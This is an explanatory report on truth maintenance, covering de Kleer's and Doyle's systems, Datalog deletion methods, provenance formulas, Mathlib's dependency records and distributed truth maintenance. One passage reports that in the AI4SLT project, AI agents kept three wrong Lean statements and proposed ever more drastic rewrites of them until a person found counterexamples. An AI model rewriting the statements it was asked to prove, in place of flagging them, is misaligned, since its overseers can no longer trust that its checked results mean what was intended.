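Suppose each component has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. A given pair of faults is then 99 times less likely than a given single fault, so the fault is most likely in A1 or M1, and the entropy is close to 1. Measuring Y would hardly help, because Y should be 6 in either case, but measuring X distinguishes the two. If X is 4, M1 is faulty, and that explains both outputs. If X is 6, no minimal diagnosis includes M1 any longer, and A1 becomes the most likely fault. De Kleer and Williams therefore measure X next.

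The same method works on the example store. The nogoods {P1, P2, P3, P6} and {P4, P6} have four minimal hitting sets: P6 alone, or P4 with any one of P1, P2 and P3. Checking the registry study (P4) is a good next step, because it is in every diagnosis except P6 alone. If the registry study is sound, the store's justifications imply that the larger trial (P6) is wrong.

Blaming P6 requires the fewest faults, since it is the only assumption that could explain the contradiction alone, but it can be more probable that P1 and P4 are both wrong. If P6, the larger trial, has a 1% chance of being wrong and P1 and P4 each have a 20% chance, the chance that P1 and P4 are both wrong is 4%, provided their errors are independent. Independence is often a reasonable assumption for components in a circuit. It is less safe for entries that share an author or a source, because one mistake can affect several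 of them.

### How labels explode

With *n* assumptions, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible environments. That is 32 for the five premises of the original store, about a million for 20 assumptions, and about 10<sup>301</sup> for 1,000. De Kleer still considered his system practical with 1,000 assumptions, because it never lists all the environments. Labels contain only the minimal ones, and a single nogood with two assumptions rules out a quarter of all environments. His program also stores each environment as a string of bits, one for each assumption, so it can merge or compare two environments very quickly.

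*An Assumption-Based TMS* argues that forcing the system to go through every environment takes clever construction, unless the problem itself has an exponential number of solutions. A shared store could easily meet that condition. Suppose a guideline rests on 20 facts, each supported by two independent studies. The spare study for each fact protects the guideline from withdrawal, but it also doubles the number of environments in the guideline's label. One study per fact is sufficient, so the label has 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) environments, one for each way of choosing the studies. None of them includes another, so the system cannot delete any.

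Ngair and Provan (1992), in *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving*, use a similar structure to prove that *n* + 1 justifications can produce a label with 2<sup>*n*</sup> environments. They also show that limiting either the length of each justification or the length of the chains alone does not prevent this exponential growth. Limiting both does, but few interesting problems fit within such limits.

Their other example is parity. A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s. Each bit has one assumption that it is 0 and another that it is 1, and four justifications derive the parity of the string so far from that bit and the parity before it. For 20 bits, this takes only 40 assumptions and 81 justifications, including the starting premise. But half of the 1,048,576 possible strings have odd parity, and each needs its own environment, so the label of "the parity is odd" has 2<sup>19</sup>,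 or 524,288, environments. Finding one such string is easy, for example a 1 followed by nineteen 0s, but recording all of them takes much more work.

Even one step of the update can be hard. Furuya and Miyano (1992), in *NP-complete Problems on Label Updating Calculation in ATMS*, proved that two questions about a new justification are NP-complete: whether it gives the entry any consistent environment, and whether it gives any environment that does not include one already in the label. The search for a valid labelling in Doyle's system is also NP-complete.

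For the question about consistency, they translated a standard logic puzzle into labels. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true", and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Each clause becomes an entry whose label lists the three ways to satisfy it, and nogoods prevent a variable from being both true and false. A justification that relies on all the clauses has a consistent environment exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The proof for the other question uses no nogoods, so the problem also arises in a store without contradictions.

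### Computing only part of a label

A store may not need every environment. Forbus and de Kleer (1988), in *Focusing the ATMS*, wanted to direct the system's effort in tasks such as design, where earlier choices determine which later choices matter. Existing methods required a full list of alternatives in advance and allowed no new information during the search. A store that many people add to would meet neither condition.

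Ngair and Provan gave each environment a cost and had the system ignore any environment whose cost was above a limit. Adding an assumption must never lower an environment's cost, so the system never discards an environment it would later need to build a lower-cost one. If the program finds no answer within the limit, it raises the limit and continues from the labels it already has.

They tested this on a store with 32 assumptions and 31 justifications, in which one entry had 2<sup>16</sup> environments. The full labels would have contained 66,192 environments, and the program ran out of memory after about 100 minutes. With a limit of eight assumptions per environment, the program finished in 15 seconds, and the labels contained 656 environments. The entry with 2<sup>16</sup> environments was left with none, because each of them needed 16 assumptions. A better cost function assigned low costs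 to half of the assumptions and high costs to the other half, and the program then found a lowest-cost environment for every entry in under 0.2 seconds. With the same costs, it found several 20-bit strings with odd parity in about three seconds.

The labels are sound, consistent and minimal, but complete only up to the cost limit. The system will therefore never keep an entry that has lost its support, but it may withdraw one that still has some. With a limit of two assumptions in the example store, C2's label would be {P4} alone. If the store then lost P4, C2 would appear to have no support, although the trial still supported it. A store could avoid most such mistakes by raising the limit and searching again before withdrawing anything important.

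A program can also diagnose faults without generating the full list of conflicts. Ngair and Provan describe a family of circuits in which the number of conflicts doubles with each added stage. At 15 stages there are 32,768 conflicts but only 31 minimal diagnoses. Their program generates a conflict only when it needs one to extend a partial diagnosis. It took 286 seconds to search for diagnoses of up to four faults, compared with 2,260 seconds for a program that tried combinations without using conflicts.

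### Compressing labels

In *CATMS*, DeCoste and Collins (1991) shortened labels by treating a conclusion as an assumption, in place of the assumptions that support it. If C2 becomes an assumption, C3's label shrinks from two environments to one, {C2, P5}. When a reader asks whether C3 holds given P4 and P5, the system first adds any assumptions that follow from these, which gives {P4, P5, C2}. This includes {C2, P5}, so C3 holds. For the guideline with 20 facts, treating each fact as an assumption would replace more than a million environments with one, but the system would have to work out at each query which facts still have a sound study supporting them.

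The program makes this change automatically when a merge would produce more than about 50 combinations. DeCoste and Collins compared it with de Kleer's own program on two problems in predicting the behaviour of physical systems:

| | Mechanical linkage: CATMS | Mechanical linkage: de Kleer's program | Two containers: CATMS | Two containers: de Kleer's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 810 | 4,270 | 135 | 188 |
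| Average environments per label | 1.46 | 9.91 | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| Minimal nogoods | 90 | 402 | 36 | 66 |
| Time (seconds) | 244.4 | 479.9 | 33.5 | 36.4 |

Compression halved the running time on the linkage and made little difference on the smaller problem. CATMS did this without some of the low-level optimisations in de Kleer's program, so the comparison probably understates its advantage. The saving depends on how many different sets of assumptions readers ask about, because the system has to expand each one.

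Some uses need the full labels. The General Diagnostic Engine has to know which components a wrong prediction depends on, and a compressed label may name only an intermediate result. In the example store, listing only {C2, P5} beside C3 would hide the fact that the recommendation ultimately rested on P1 or P4.

### When each design works better

Doyle's system does its work whenever someone changes an assumption, whereas de Kleer's does the same work in advance, when it computes the labels. Forbus and de Kleer conclude that Doyle's design is more efficient when the accepted assumptions seldom change, and de Kleer's when they change often relative to the number of questions asked about each set. De Kleer also notes that his design suits tasks that need all or a good share of the solutions, and that making it stop at one takes extra effort.

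In a store where everyone accepts the same premises and withdrawals are rare, most environments would never affect an answer, and Doyle's design would need only one mark per entry and an occasional round of relabelling. De Kleer's design is worth the extra bookkeeping when readers disagree about the premises, want to compare what would follow from each side of a dispute, or need to trace a contradiction to every combination of assumptions that could explain it.

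Ngair and Provan show that the worst-case running time grows exponentially only with the number of assumptions, and much more slowly with the number of entries and justifications. Forbus and de Kleer therefore advise marking as few entries as possible as assumptions. This is easy in a circuit, where the engineer knows which components might fail, but harder in a collection of research findings, where any premise could turn out to be false. Withdrawing a premise that nobody had marked would require the recomputation that labels are supposed to avoid.

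Doyle's design is also better at drawing conclusions from a lack of evidence, because the basic assumption-based system has no out-lists. Ngair and Provan examine one proposal for adding an equivalent and find that it gives a single entry 2<sup>*n*</sup> environments for *n* assumptions.

Databases usually keep one current set of facts and change it constantly, so most of their methods for withdrawing derived results work more like Doyle's. But database researchers have also developed the provenance polynomial, which is closely related to de Kleer's label.

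## Deleting facts from databases that store derived results

Many databases work out the answers to common questions in advance and store them alongside the original data. If someone deletes part of that data, the database has to correct the stored answers too. Researchers call these stored answers a *materialisation* and often study them in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that several commercial databases use.

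The *base facts*, which people enter directly, correspond to premises, and each application of a rule corresponds to a justification. One rule can apply millions of times. For example, a database can use the rule "if A has the same home town as B, and B has the same home town as C, then A has the same home town as C" to derive a fact about every pair of people in a town.

After a deletion, the database should contain what it would have derived from the remaining base facts alone. Martins and Shapiro set the same standard for belief revision. A full rebuild would meet this standard, but it repeats nearly all the earlier work when only a few facts have changed. Practical systems usually let users delete only base facts, because there is often no single right way to remove a derived one. To remove C1 from the example store, a database could drop either P1 or P2.

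A truth maintenance system could handle these deletions, but Motik, Nenov and colleagues (2015) judge in *Incremental Update of Datalog Materialisation* that it often needs too much time and space on large datasets. One of their test datasets, a catalogue of art collections called Claros, had 534 million facts and 12.9 billion derivations after the rules had run. Storing every justification would therefore take about 24 records per fact on average. The main database methods store only a few numbers per fact, or nothing extra.

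### Counting derivations

The counting method stores the number of rule applications that produce each fact. In the example store, C1 has a count of 1, C2 has 2 (one from the trial and one from the registry study), and C3 has 1. When someone deletes P1, the database finds the rule application that used it and lowers C1's count to 0. It deletes C1, finds the rule application that used C1, and lowers C2's count to 1. C2 stays, so the database doesn't need to check C3. If someone then deletes P4, the counts of C2 and C3 fall to 0.

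This method does very little unnecessary work as long as no fact can depend on itself. Motik, Nenov and colleagues prove in *Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations Revisited* that, under this condition, their version considers only the derivations that the change adds or removes.

Counting derivations fails when support is circular. In the version of the store where the guideline, C3, also supports C2, C2 has a count of 3. Deleting P1 and P4 removes two of C2's derivations, but the one through C3 remains. C3 keeps its count of 1 because C2 is still there, so both stay in the database with no evidence behind them.

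Keeping a separate count for each round of inference solves this problem. Suppose the database applies its rules in rounds, each using facts from earlier rounds. In round 1 it derives C1 from P1 and P2, and C2 from P4. In round 2 it derives C2 again, from the trial, and C3 from C2 and P5. In round 3 it derives C2 a third time, from C3. Without P1 and P4, round 1 produces neither C1 nor C2, so round 2 cannot produce C2 or C3, round 3 cannot produce C2, and all the counts fall to 0.

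### Deleting first and restoring afterwards

Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian published a method in 1993 that handles circles and stores nothing extra. Their method, *delete-and-rederive*, has three steps:

1. Delete the base fact and everything that the rules derive from it, directly or through other facts, even if there is other support.
2. Restore each deleted fact that a rule can derive from the facts that are left.
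3. Apply the rules to the restored facts, and repeat until nothing more comes back.

When someone deletes P1, step 1 also removes C1, C2 and C3. Step 2 restores C2 from P4, and step 3 restores C3 from C2 and P5. C1 stays deleted. The guideline circle causes no problem, for the same reason as in Doyle's procedure.

Doyle's system would leave C2 and C3 in place if C2's current support were the registry study. Delete-and-rederive doesn't record current support, so it always removes both.

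This over-withdrawal is temporary, but it can waste a lot of work. Suppose A and B each imply the first fact in a chain of 1,000, where each fact implies the next. Deleting A removes all 1,000, and the database then restores them one by one from B.

Dividing the rules into layers reduces the waste. The database finishes deleting and restoring facts in one layer before it starts on the next. If C2 and C3 are in different layers, it restores C2 before it processes C3, so it never deletes C3. Facts that support one another in a circle must share a layer, so layering does not help with them.

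### Looking for other support first

The *backward/forward* method (Motik et al., 2015) checks whether a fact has other support before deleting it. After someone deletes P1, the program finds no other derivation of C1, so it deletes C1. It then searches backwards from C2 through the rules that could produce it. One of these rules needs only P4, which is still in the database, so C2 stays and the program never examines C3.

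A backward search can also get caught in a circle, because C2 could follow from C3, which could follow from C2. One remedy is to forbid using a fact in its own proof, but the program may then try the same facts in every possible order. Motik and colleagues give an example with *n* facts in which this takes (*n* − 1)! steps, or about 10<sup>17</sup> for 20 facts.

The backward/forward method instead searches backwards only to list the facts that could matter, visiting each one once. It then works forwards from the base facts on the list to see what they prove. If the store contains the guideline circle and someone deletes P1 and P4, the base facts left on the list are P2, P3 and P5. These prove neither C2 nor C3, so the program deletes both.

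### How long deletion takes

Motik and colleagues timed both methods on several large datasets. Two of these, LUBM and UOBM, contain artificial data about universities. The version of Claros shown here includes extra rules that give facts many derivations.

| Dataset | Base facts deleted | Facts that had to go | Facts removed at first by delete-and-rederive | Delete-and-rederive (seconds) | Backward/forward (seconds) | Full rebuild (seconds) |
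|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 5,000 | 5,500 | 55,500 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 101.8 |
| UOBM | 100 | 160 | 1.8 billion | 8,797.6 | 5.4 | 3,482.0 |
| Claros | 7,500 | 609,600 | 6.5 million | 7,419.1 | 19.5 | 4,855.0 |
| Claros | 10,000 | 780,800 | 6.8 million | 7,557.9 | 3,907.2 | 5,621.3 |

On the UOBM benchmark, delete-and-rederive removed 1.8 billion facts to find the 160 that needed to be deleted, and took two and a half times as long as a full rebuild.

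The cause was relations such as "has the same home town as", which link every member of a group to every other. A group of *n* people has *n*<sup>2</sup> of these facts and *n*<sup>3</sup> derivations, because any member can connect two others. The largest such group in Claros had 2,270 places, which gives about 5.2 million facts and 11.7 billion derivations. When someone deletes one link, delete-and-rederive removes every link in the group and then rederives those that still hold, even if the deleted link still follows from the others and nothing should change. The amount of work depends on how many facts the rules can derive from the deleted one, even if few of them have lost their support.

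The backward/forward method is fast when other support is easy to find. But to show that a link no longer holds, it has to rule out every way the link could still be derived. In the Claros test with 7,500 deletions, all the large groups stayed intact. With 10,000 deletions, one group lost a single member, and the time rose from 19.5 seconds to over an hour.

Motik and colleagues later compared the methods, including counting with separate rounds, on 12 combinations of data and rules. When they deleted 1,000 random base facts, the backward/forward method was usually the fastest. Layering made delete-and-rederive almost six times faster on average. Counting needed the fewest derivations but typically took about 60 times as long as the fastest method, because it went through most of the database to reconstruct the rounds. That fixed overhead mattered less for large deletions, where counting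 usually did best.

Counting can also make the other two methods faster. Hu, Motik and Horrocks combined it with each of them and found the hybrids usually faster, sometimes by orders of magnitude (*Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, 2018). In the hybrid with delete-and-rederive, the count leaves out derivations through recursive rules, which can form circles (*Modular Materialisation of Datalog Programs*, 2018). Deletion stops at any fact whose count stays above 0. In the store with the guideline circle, C2 would have a count of 2, from the trial and the registry study. Deleting P1 lowers it to 1, so the program can stop there without a search.

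### Provenance as a formula

With these methods, the database has to carry out a deletion to find out what it removes. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, instead attach a formula to each derived fact, which shows the effect of any deletion. The formulas for the example store are:

- C1 = P1·P2
- C2 = P1·P2·P3 + P4
- C3 = (P1·P2·P3 + P4)·P5

Multiplication means a derivation uses facts together, and addition means there are alternative derivations. Setting a premise to 0 deletes it. If P1 is 0, C1 becomes 0, C2 becomes P4, and C3 becomes P4·P5, so only C1 loses its support. If P4 is also 0, all three become 0.

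A list of the facts that contributed to a result would not be enough to determine whether the result survives a deletion. Green and colleagues give an example of two query results that both come from the facts *r* and *s*. The first has the formula 2*r*<sup>2</sup> + *rs*, meaning that two derivations use *r* twice and a third uses *r* and *s* once each. The second has the formula 2*s*<sup>2</sup> + *rs*. Deleting *r* removes the first result, because all its derivations use *r*, but the second survives because two of its derivations use only *s*.

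A *semiring* is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual laws of arithmetic, except that subtraction and division need not be possible. The same formula gives different information in different semirings. With whole numbers, if every premise is 1, the formula counts complete derivations and gives 2 for both C2 and C3. Another semiring uses values from 0 to 1, with addition taking the larger of two values and multiplication the smaller. If these values represent confidence, C2 is as credible as the weakest premise in its best derivation. With 0.6 for P1, 0.9 for P2 and P3, and 0.8 for P4, C2 gets 0.8, but it would get 0.6 without P4.

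In the Boolean version, each premise is true or false, addition means "or", and multiplication means "and". Using a premise twice is then the same as using it once. A derivation also adds nothing if another one needs only some of its premises, so P4 + P4·P5 is just P4. C2's formula becomes "(P1 and P2 and P3) or P4", which matches its label in de Kleer's system, {P1, P2, P3} and {P4}. That system drops P4·P5 for the same reason. These formulas have no negation, so they have no counterpart to a nogood.

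A formula can be as long as a label when it is multiplied out. For the guideline that rests on 20 facts with two studies each, it has over a million terms. The factored form, (A1 + B1)·(A2 + B2)·…·(A20 + B20), has only 40 symbols, and setting A1 to 0 works just as well in it. A database can keep provenance just as compact by storing it as a graph in which each step appears once.

The data-sharing system ORCHESTRA stores provenance as a graph. Green and colleagues developed their theory partly to handle deletions in this system and to let its users decide which data to trust. A slide by Tannen, reproduced in Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management*, puts the overhead at about 30%, without separating time from storage. The figure would probably be much higher for data like Claros, which has 24 derivations per fact. Keeping counts adds less overhead, and in the later tests by Motik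 and colleagues it added about 17% to the average time for a full rebuild.

Circular support makes the formula infinite. With the guideline circle, C2 = P1·P2·P3 + P4 + C3, and C3 = C2·P5. Substituting one into the other again and again gives:

C2 = (P1·P2·P3 + P4)·(1 + P5 + P5<sup>2</sup> + P5<sup>3</sup> + …)

Each extra P5 represents another trip around the circle. If P1 and P4 are 0, the first bracket is 0, so C2 is also 0, however many trips the second bracket contains. In the Boolean version, the second bracket is always true, so C2 has the same formula as without the circle. Green and colleagues give an algorithm that reaches this result in a finite number of steps by ignoring any new derivation that needs all the premises of one it has already found.

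### What makes the database case easy

Delete-and-rederive and the backward/forward method keep no dependency records, because they can find the derivations again whenever they need them by running the database's explicit rules. A store of prose entries has no such rules, so it has to record each dependency when the author writes the entry.

Re-derivation in a database is also exact, so a fact that delete-and-rederive removes by mistake comes back unchanged, and the mistake wastes only computing time. A language model may not reproduce an entry exactly, so every unnecessary withdrawal from a store it maintains could damage a sound entry. Looking for other support before withdrawing an entry is therefore worthwhile, even when the search takes longer than deleting and restoring the entry would.

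## Lean's mathematical library, where every dependency is recorded

A database's explicit rules let it re-derive a deleted fact exactly. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, applies the same precision to entries that people write. An author states a definition or theorem in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, and Lean checks that every step follows. Lean's main library, Mathlib, is a concept store with hundreds of authors.

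In August 2026, Mathlib had 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors, according to Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026). Software generated many of the theorems and definitions. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports 73 contributors and 140,000 lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments. A similar count in November 2025, posted in *2 million*, a discussion begun by van Doorn (2025), gave about 1.25 million lines, which is growth of a little over 40% a year.

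### How Lean records dependencies

Authors usually write a proof as a series of short commands, such as one that simplifies an expression. Lean turns these into a *proof term*, a complete formal expression that names every definition and theorem the proof uses. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* then checks the term. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) also uses names to define direct dependencies. Entry A depends directly on entry B if B's name occurs in A's statement, proof or definition. Following these names from entry to entry gives everything A depends on, directly or indirectly.

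Authors therefore don't have to declare dependencies and can't forget one. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted 8.4 million dependency edges among 308,129 entries, or about 27 per entry. The source code doesn't show 74.2% of these edges. When someone writes *a* + 0 = *a*, for example, Lean adds references to the general definitions behind the plus sign and the numeral.

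Many of the recorded dependencies are of little interest to a mathematician. The second most cited entry, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that everything equals itself, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem is not in the top 100. Counting an entry's dependents mostly measures how often Lean's basic machinery comes up.

Lean processes entries in order, and each can refer only to earlier ones, so all support is well-founded. In the example store, C2 and C3 could not support each other, because whichever came first would have to cite an entry that did not exist yet.

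Each theorem has only one proof, and so only one justification. To keep both arguments for C2, an author would have to store them as two theorems with different names, and the proof of C3 would normally cite one of them. If the cited theorem failed, C3 would fail too, until someone changed the citation to the other.

### Finding an unproved gap

An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean gives a warning but accepts the theorem, and other authors can build on it. Here is an example in three lines:

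```lean
theorem gap : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem result : 5 = 2 + 2 := gap.symm
#print axioms result
```

The first line states something false and leaves out the proof. The second swaps the two sides of the equation. Nothing is missing from the second proof itself, and the editor shows the same blue check marks beside it as beside a sound theorem. The third line asks which axioms `result` depends on, and Lean replies:

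```text
'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The word `sorry` stands for an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The command finds `sorryAx` no matter how many steps upstream it was used. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends checking that the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. A reader who has seen only one theorem can therefore find out whether its proof, or any proof it depends on, has a gap.

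The list is like a label with a single environment in de Kleer's system. An author building on an unproved conjecture can declare it as an axiom, and its name will appear on the list of every theorem that relies on it. All uses of `sorry` share one axiom, so the list shows that there is a gap but not where it is.

### Changing a definition that others use

To change a definition, a contributor edits it in a copy of the library, and Lean rebuilds the files that depend on that definition. Lean reports an error wherever a proof no longer works. The contributor repairs these proofs and submits the whole change for review. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program adds the change to the main library only if everything still builds.

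Mathlib's contributors thus repair dependents before a change is accepted, whereas a truth maintenance system withdraws them afterwards. Readers never see a half-corrected library, but a known mistake in a central definition stays in place until someone has repaired everything that depends on it.

Checking is quick. Ullrich (2026), in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, reports that a server built more than 9,000 files in 9 minutes 30 seconds, using the equivalent of about 23 processor cores. A change to a basic file can affect much of the library. Over a fifth of the entries that Li and colleagues studied directly cite the fact that everything equals itself. The longest chain of files, each importing the one before, had 153 layers. Extra processors help less with such a chain because Lean has to work through it in order.

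One refactor changed how Mathlib defines sets with both an arithmetic operation and an ordering. The library used to have a separate definition for each combination of algebraic structure and type of ordering, and Lean spent a lot of time searching through them. Yuyang Zhao split each combination into its algebra, its ordering and a statement that the two are compatible. Baanen and colleagues report that this cut the time for such searches by 20% and made the whole library build 6% faster.

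Old definitions such as `LinearOrderedField` disappeared in the process, which could break projects outside Mathlib that used them. Some users stay on an old version. *Evolving of Mathlib* (Zhang, 2025) describes working with version 4.18.0, the last stable one with these definitions, because a research dataset had been built on it. When contributors only rename an entry, they keep the old name for several months with a warning that gives the new one.

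The largest repair came when Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, because the two versions were incompatible. Mario Carneiro wrote a program that translated as much of the library as it could, and contributors fixed the rest. They moved about a million lines in 10 months. Where a faithful translation was impossible, they used a workaround and left a note. There were over 5,000 of these notes in 2023 and about 1,500 in August 2025.

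### Stopping when nothing has changed

A *build system* determines which files need rebuilding after a change. With *early cutoff*, if a rebuilt item is the same as before, the system does not go on to rebuild the items that depend on it. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2018) presents a framework for comparing build systems, and the expanded 2020 version lists early cutoff among the properties on which they differ.

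Suppose someone corrects P2 in the example store from 140 participants to 150. The store has to recheck C1, but C1 still states that the trial is adequately powered. With early cutoff, the store would not recheck C2 or C3.

Mathlib has had a form of early cutoff since November 2025, when it adopted Lean's new module system. The system divides each file into a public part, which other files can use, and a private part. Proofs are always private, because later theorems rely on an earlier theorem's statement, not its proof. If someone rewrites a proof, Lean rechecks that file and stops there because the public part hasn't changed. In *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*, Morrison (2025) edited a proof in the middle of the library, and the rebuild was instant.

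Adding a public theorem still triggers a rebuild of every downstream file, even if none of them uses it. Li and colleagues found that a typical file uses only 1.6% of the entries it imports, so most downstream files probably don't need the new theorem. In April 2026, Lean's developers were adding a cache that could reuse earlier results even when something further upstream had changed. Morrison also expects changes to definitions to cause fewer unnecessary rebuilds. Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of fractions, but most later theorems use only the properties of the real numbers, so it should eventually be possible to change the construction without rechecking those theorems.

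### Wrong definitions that pass every check

If someone wrote the example store in Lean, P1 would probably become a definition saying that a trial is "adequately powered" if it has over 100 participants. C1 would follow from this definition and P2, and Lean would accept the proof. The statistician's objection would never come up, because it concerns the definition, not the reasoning. As the Language Reference points out, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant.

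*Formal Conjectures* (2026), from a team led by Google DeepMind, documents many such errors. It describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics.

One was a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3*x* + 5. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, so the coefficients of 3*x* + 5 are 5, 3, 0, 0 and so on. The definition required all of them to be odd, but zero is even, so no polynomial qualified. Anyone could therefore have proved that "every polynomial with odd coefficients" had any property. The corrected definition ignores the zeros after the highest power.

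Many of these mistakes come to light during attempts at a proof, because a misstated problem is often suspiciously easy. Paul Erdős and András Hajnal, for example, posed a problem about colouring the points of an infinite network so that linked points have different colours. Their 1968 paper required certain parts of the network to need *at most* a countably infinite number of colours. Erdős left out "at most" in a 1969 paper, and a draft version in Lean omitted it too. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's proof-finding program, and commenters on a website about Erdős's problems then found trivial solutions, which revealed the mistake.

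Mistakes remain even in statements that experts have reviewed. An audit of 100 statements from the collection's first release found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

AI agents can also miss errors in their own statements. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, three wrong statements survived several rounds of checking by the agents. The agents could not complete the proofs and kept proposing more drastic rewrites until a person found counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking the statement as well as the proof whenever a `sorry` persists.

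A more direct safeguard is to test each new definition on simple cases. Trying to prove that 3*x* + 5 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition immediately, because the proof would have been impossible. Over a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts of this kind.

Even a deliberate convention can mislead readers about what a theorem means if they don't know the definitions behind it. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. Mathlib similarly defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0. These conventions make many theorems simpler to state.

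Once someone notices a wrong definition and corrects it, Lean uses the dependency records to rebuild everything that depends on it, and any proof that relied on the mistake fails. The proofs that still pass are valid under the new definition, though someone may need to check that their theorems still mean what their authors intended.

Every theorem also relies on the kernel, which does not appear on any list of axioms. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that a malicious program could exploit to make the kernel accept a false theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the bug and its fix. No dependency record could have identified the theorems at risk, but none was needed because users can recheck the whole library with the corrected kernel or with independently written ones.

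## Shared stores with several writers: distributed truth maintenance and MemTX

Mathlib's hundreds of authors contribute to one library, and a change enters it only if the whole library still builds. Other groups of reasoners have no such check. Each member keeps its own beliefs, shares some of them, and may later withdraw one that another member already relies on. By the late 1980s, researchers were extending truth maintenance to such groups, whose members they call *agents*, under the name *distributed truth maintenance*.

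### How much agreement to require

David Bridgeland and Michael Huhns proposed a distributed system in 1990. Each agent has a justification-based system like Doyle's, and the designers had to decide how far the agents should agree with one another. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a set of lecture slides, lists four grades of consistency:

| Grade | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
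| Inconsistency | An agent contradicts itself | Nobody can rely on that agent |
| Local consistency | Each agent's own beliefs are consistent | Agents with no other connection cannot work together effectively |
| Local-and-shared consistency | Each agent is consistent, and agents agree on any belief they share | Conflicts can remain between beliefs that agents keep to themselves |
| Global consistency | All the agents' beliefs are consistent when combined | Impractical where agents are independent and can join freely |

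Bridgeland and Huhns aimed for local-and-shared consistency. Global consistency would require agents to compare even their private beliefs. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and checking every pair would still miss a contradiction that arises only when three agents' beliefs are combined. If agents must agree only on the beliefs they share, a change involves only the agents that hold the affected belief.

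The drawback is that a conflict can stay hidden. One agent might privately know that the registry study in the example store mixed up its patient records, while another relies on that study. Each agent's own beliefs are consistent, and the system can't detect the conflict between them until one agent communicates its belief.

### A withdrawal that passes between agents

In this design, a belief is *internal* to an agent that has a valid justification for it, and *external* to an agent that holds it only because another agent asserted it. At least one agent must hold each shared belief internally. Two agents therefore can't keep believing a claim solely because each has asserted it to the other.

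Suppose a research group holds P1 to P4 and has derived C1 and C2. A guideline group holds P5 and asks whether drug D lowers blood pressure. The research group sends C2, and the guideline group stores it as external, without a justification but with a note of who shares it. The guideline group then derives C3, the recommendation, from C2 and P5.

| Entry | Held by | At first | Without P1 | Without P1 and P4 |
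|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Research group | internal | out | out |
| C2 | Research group | internal | internal | out |
| C2 | Guideline group | external | external | out |
| C3 | Guideline group | internal | internal | out |

If C2's current support is the registry study, the research group can withdraw P1 without sending a message. C1 goes out, and nothing the guideline group holds changes. When the research group also withdraws P4, C2 has no justification left. The research group sends one message to relabel C2, and the guideline group's system then labels C3 out, without the group ever needing to see P1 or P4.

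If C2's current support had been the trial, withdrawing P1 would have temporarily unlabeled C2. An agent that unlabels a shared belief must have every other holder unlabel it too, so both groups would have had to relabel before reaching the same answer again.

The general procedure has three steps:

1. Remove the labels from the changed entry and from entries that may depend on it, in every agent that shares them.
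2. Choose new labels for the shared entries.
3. Have each affected agent label its private entries to fit. If one of them cannot, try other labels for the shared entries, or unlabel a different set and start again.

Each retry requires more messages, so the procedure tries to involve as few agents and change as few beliefs as possible. *Multiagent truth maintenance* (Huhns and Bridgeland, 1991) shows that if a consistent state exists, the procedure will either find it or report failure.

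The rule about internal beliefs does not by itself prevent circular support across agents. For example, the research group might also accept C3 as a reason for C2. After losing P1 and P4, it could then still hold C2 internally because of C3, while the guideline group held C3 internally because of C2. The agents also need to check that support is well-founded across all agents.

### Sending reasons, and allowing disagreement

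The guideline group received C2 without the reasons for it. If its members later learn that the registry mixed up its records, they can't tell that this affects C2. Thilo Horstmann, whose work appears in *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, a workshop collection edited by Paulokat (1992), proposed that agents send a belief's foundations along with it. The guideline group could then warn the research group that P4 had failed. Horstmann also required agents' shared beliefs to be well-founded.

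Sending reasons makes messages longer, so Horstmann's agents send a compact version of each proof instead of every step. They may disagree about matters irrelevant to the question at hand.

*DATMS* (Mason and Johnson, 1989) bases its distributed system on de Kleer's design, which lets agents disagree even about results they have exchanged. One application was monitoring nuclear test bans with a network of seismic stations. One station might assume that a signal came from an earthquake, while another assumes it came from an explosion. Each can use the other's partial results as clues without adopting its assumptions.

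In the example store, the research group could send C2 with its label. If the two groups disagreed about the registry study, they would not need to exchange more messages to agree on one status for C2. But labels can be very long, and a reader may get different answers from different agents. Malheiro, Jennings and Oliveira (1994) also let agents take different views of the same fact, as long as each can justify its own.

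Even where agreement is desirable, reaching it may not be worth the effort. Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, argue that agents should revise part of a plan only if they expect to gain more from finding and revising it than from using it as is. By that standard, it is worth sending many messages when a premise behind a prescription is withdrawn, but perhaps none when the premise supports a rarely read footnote.

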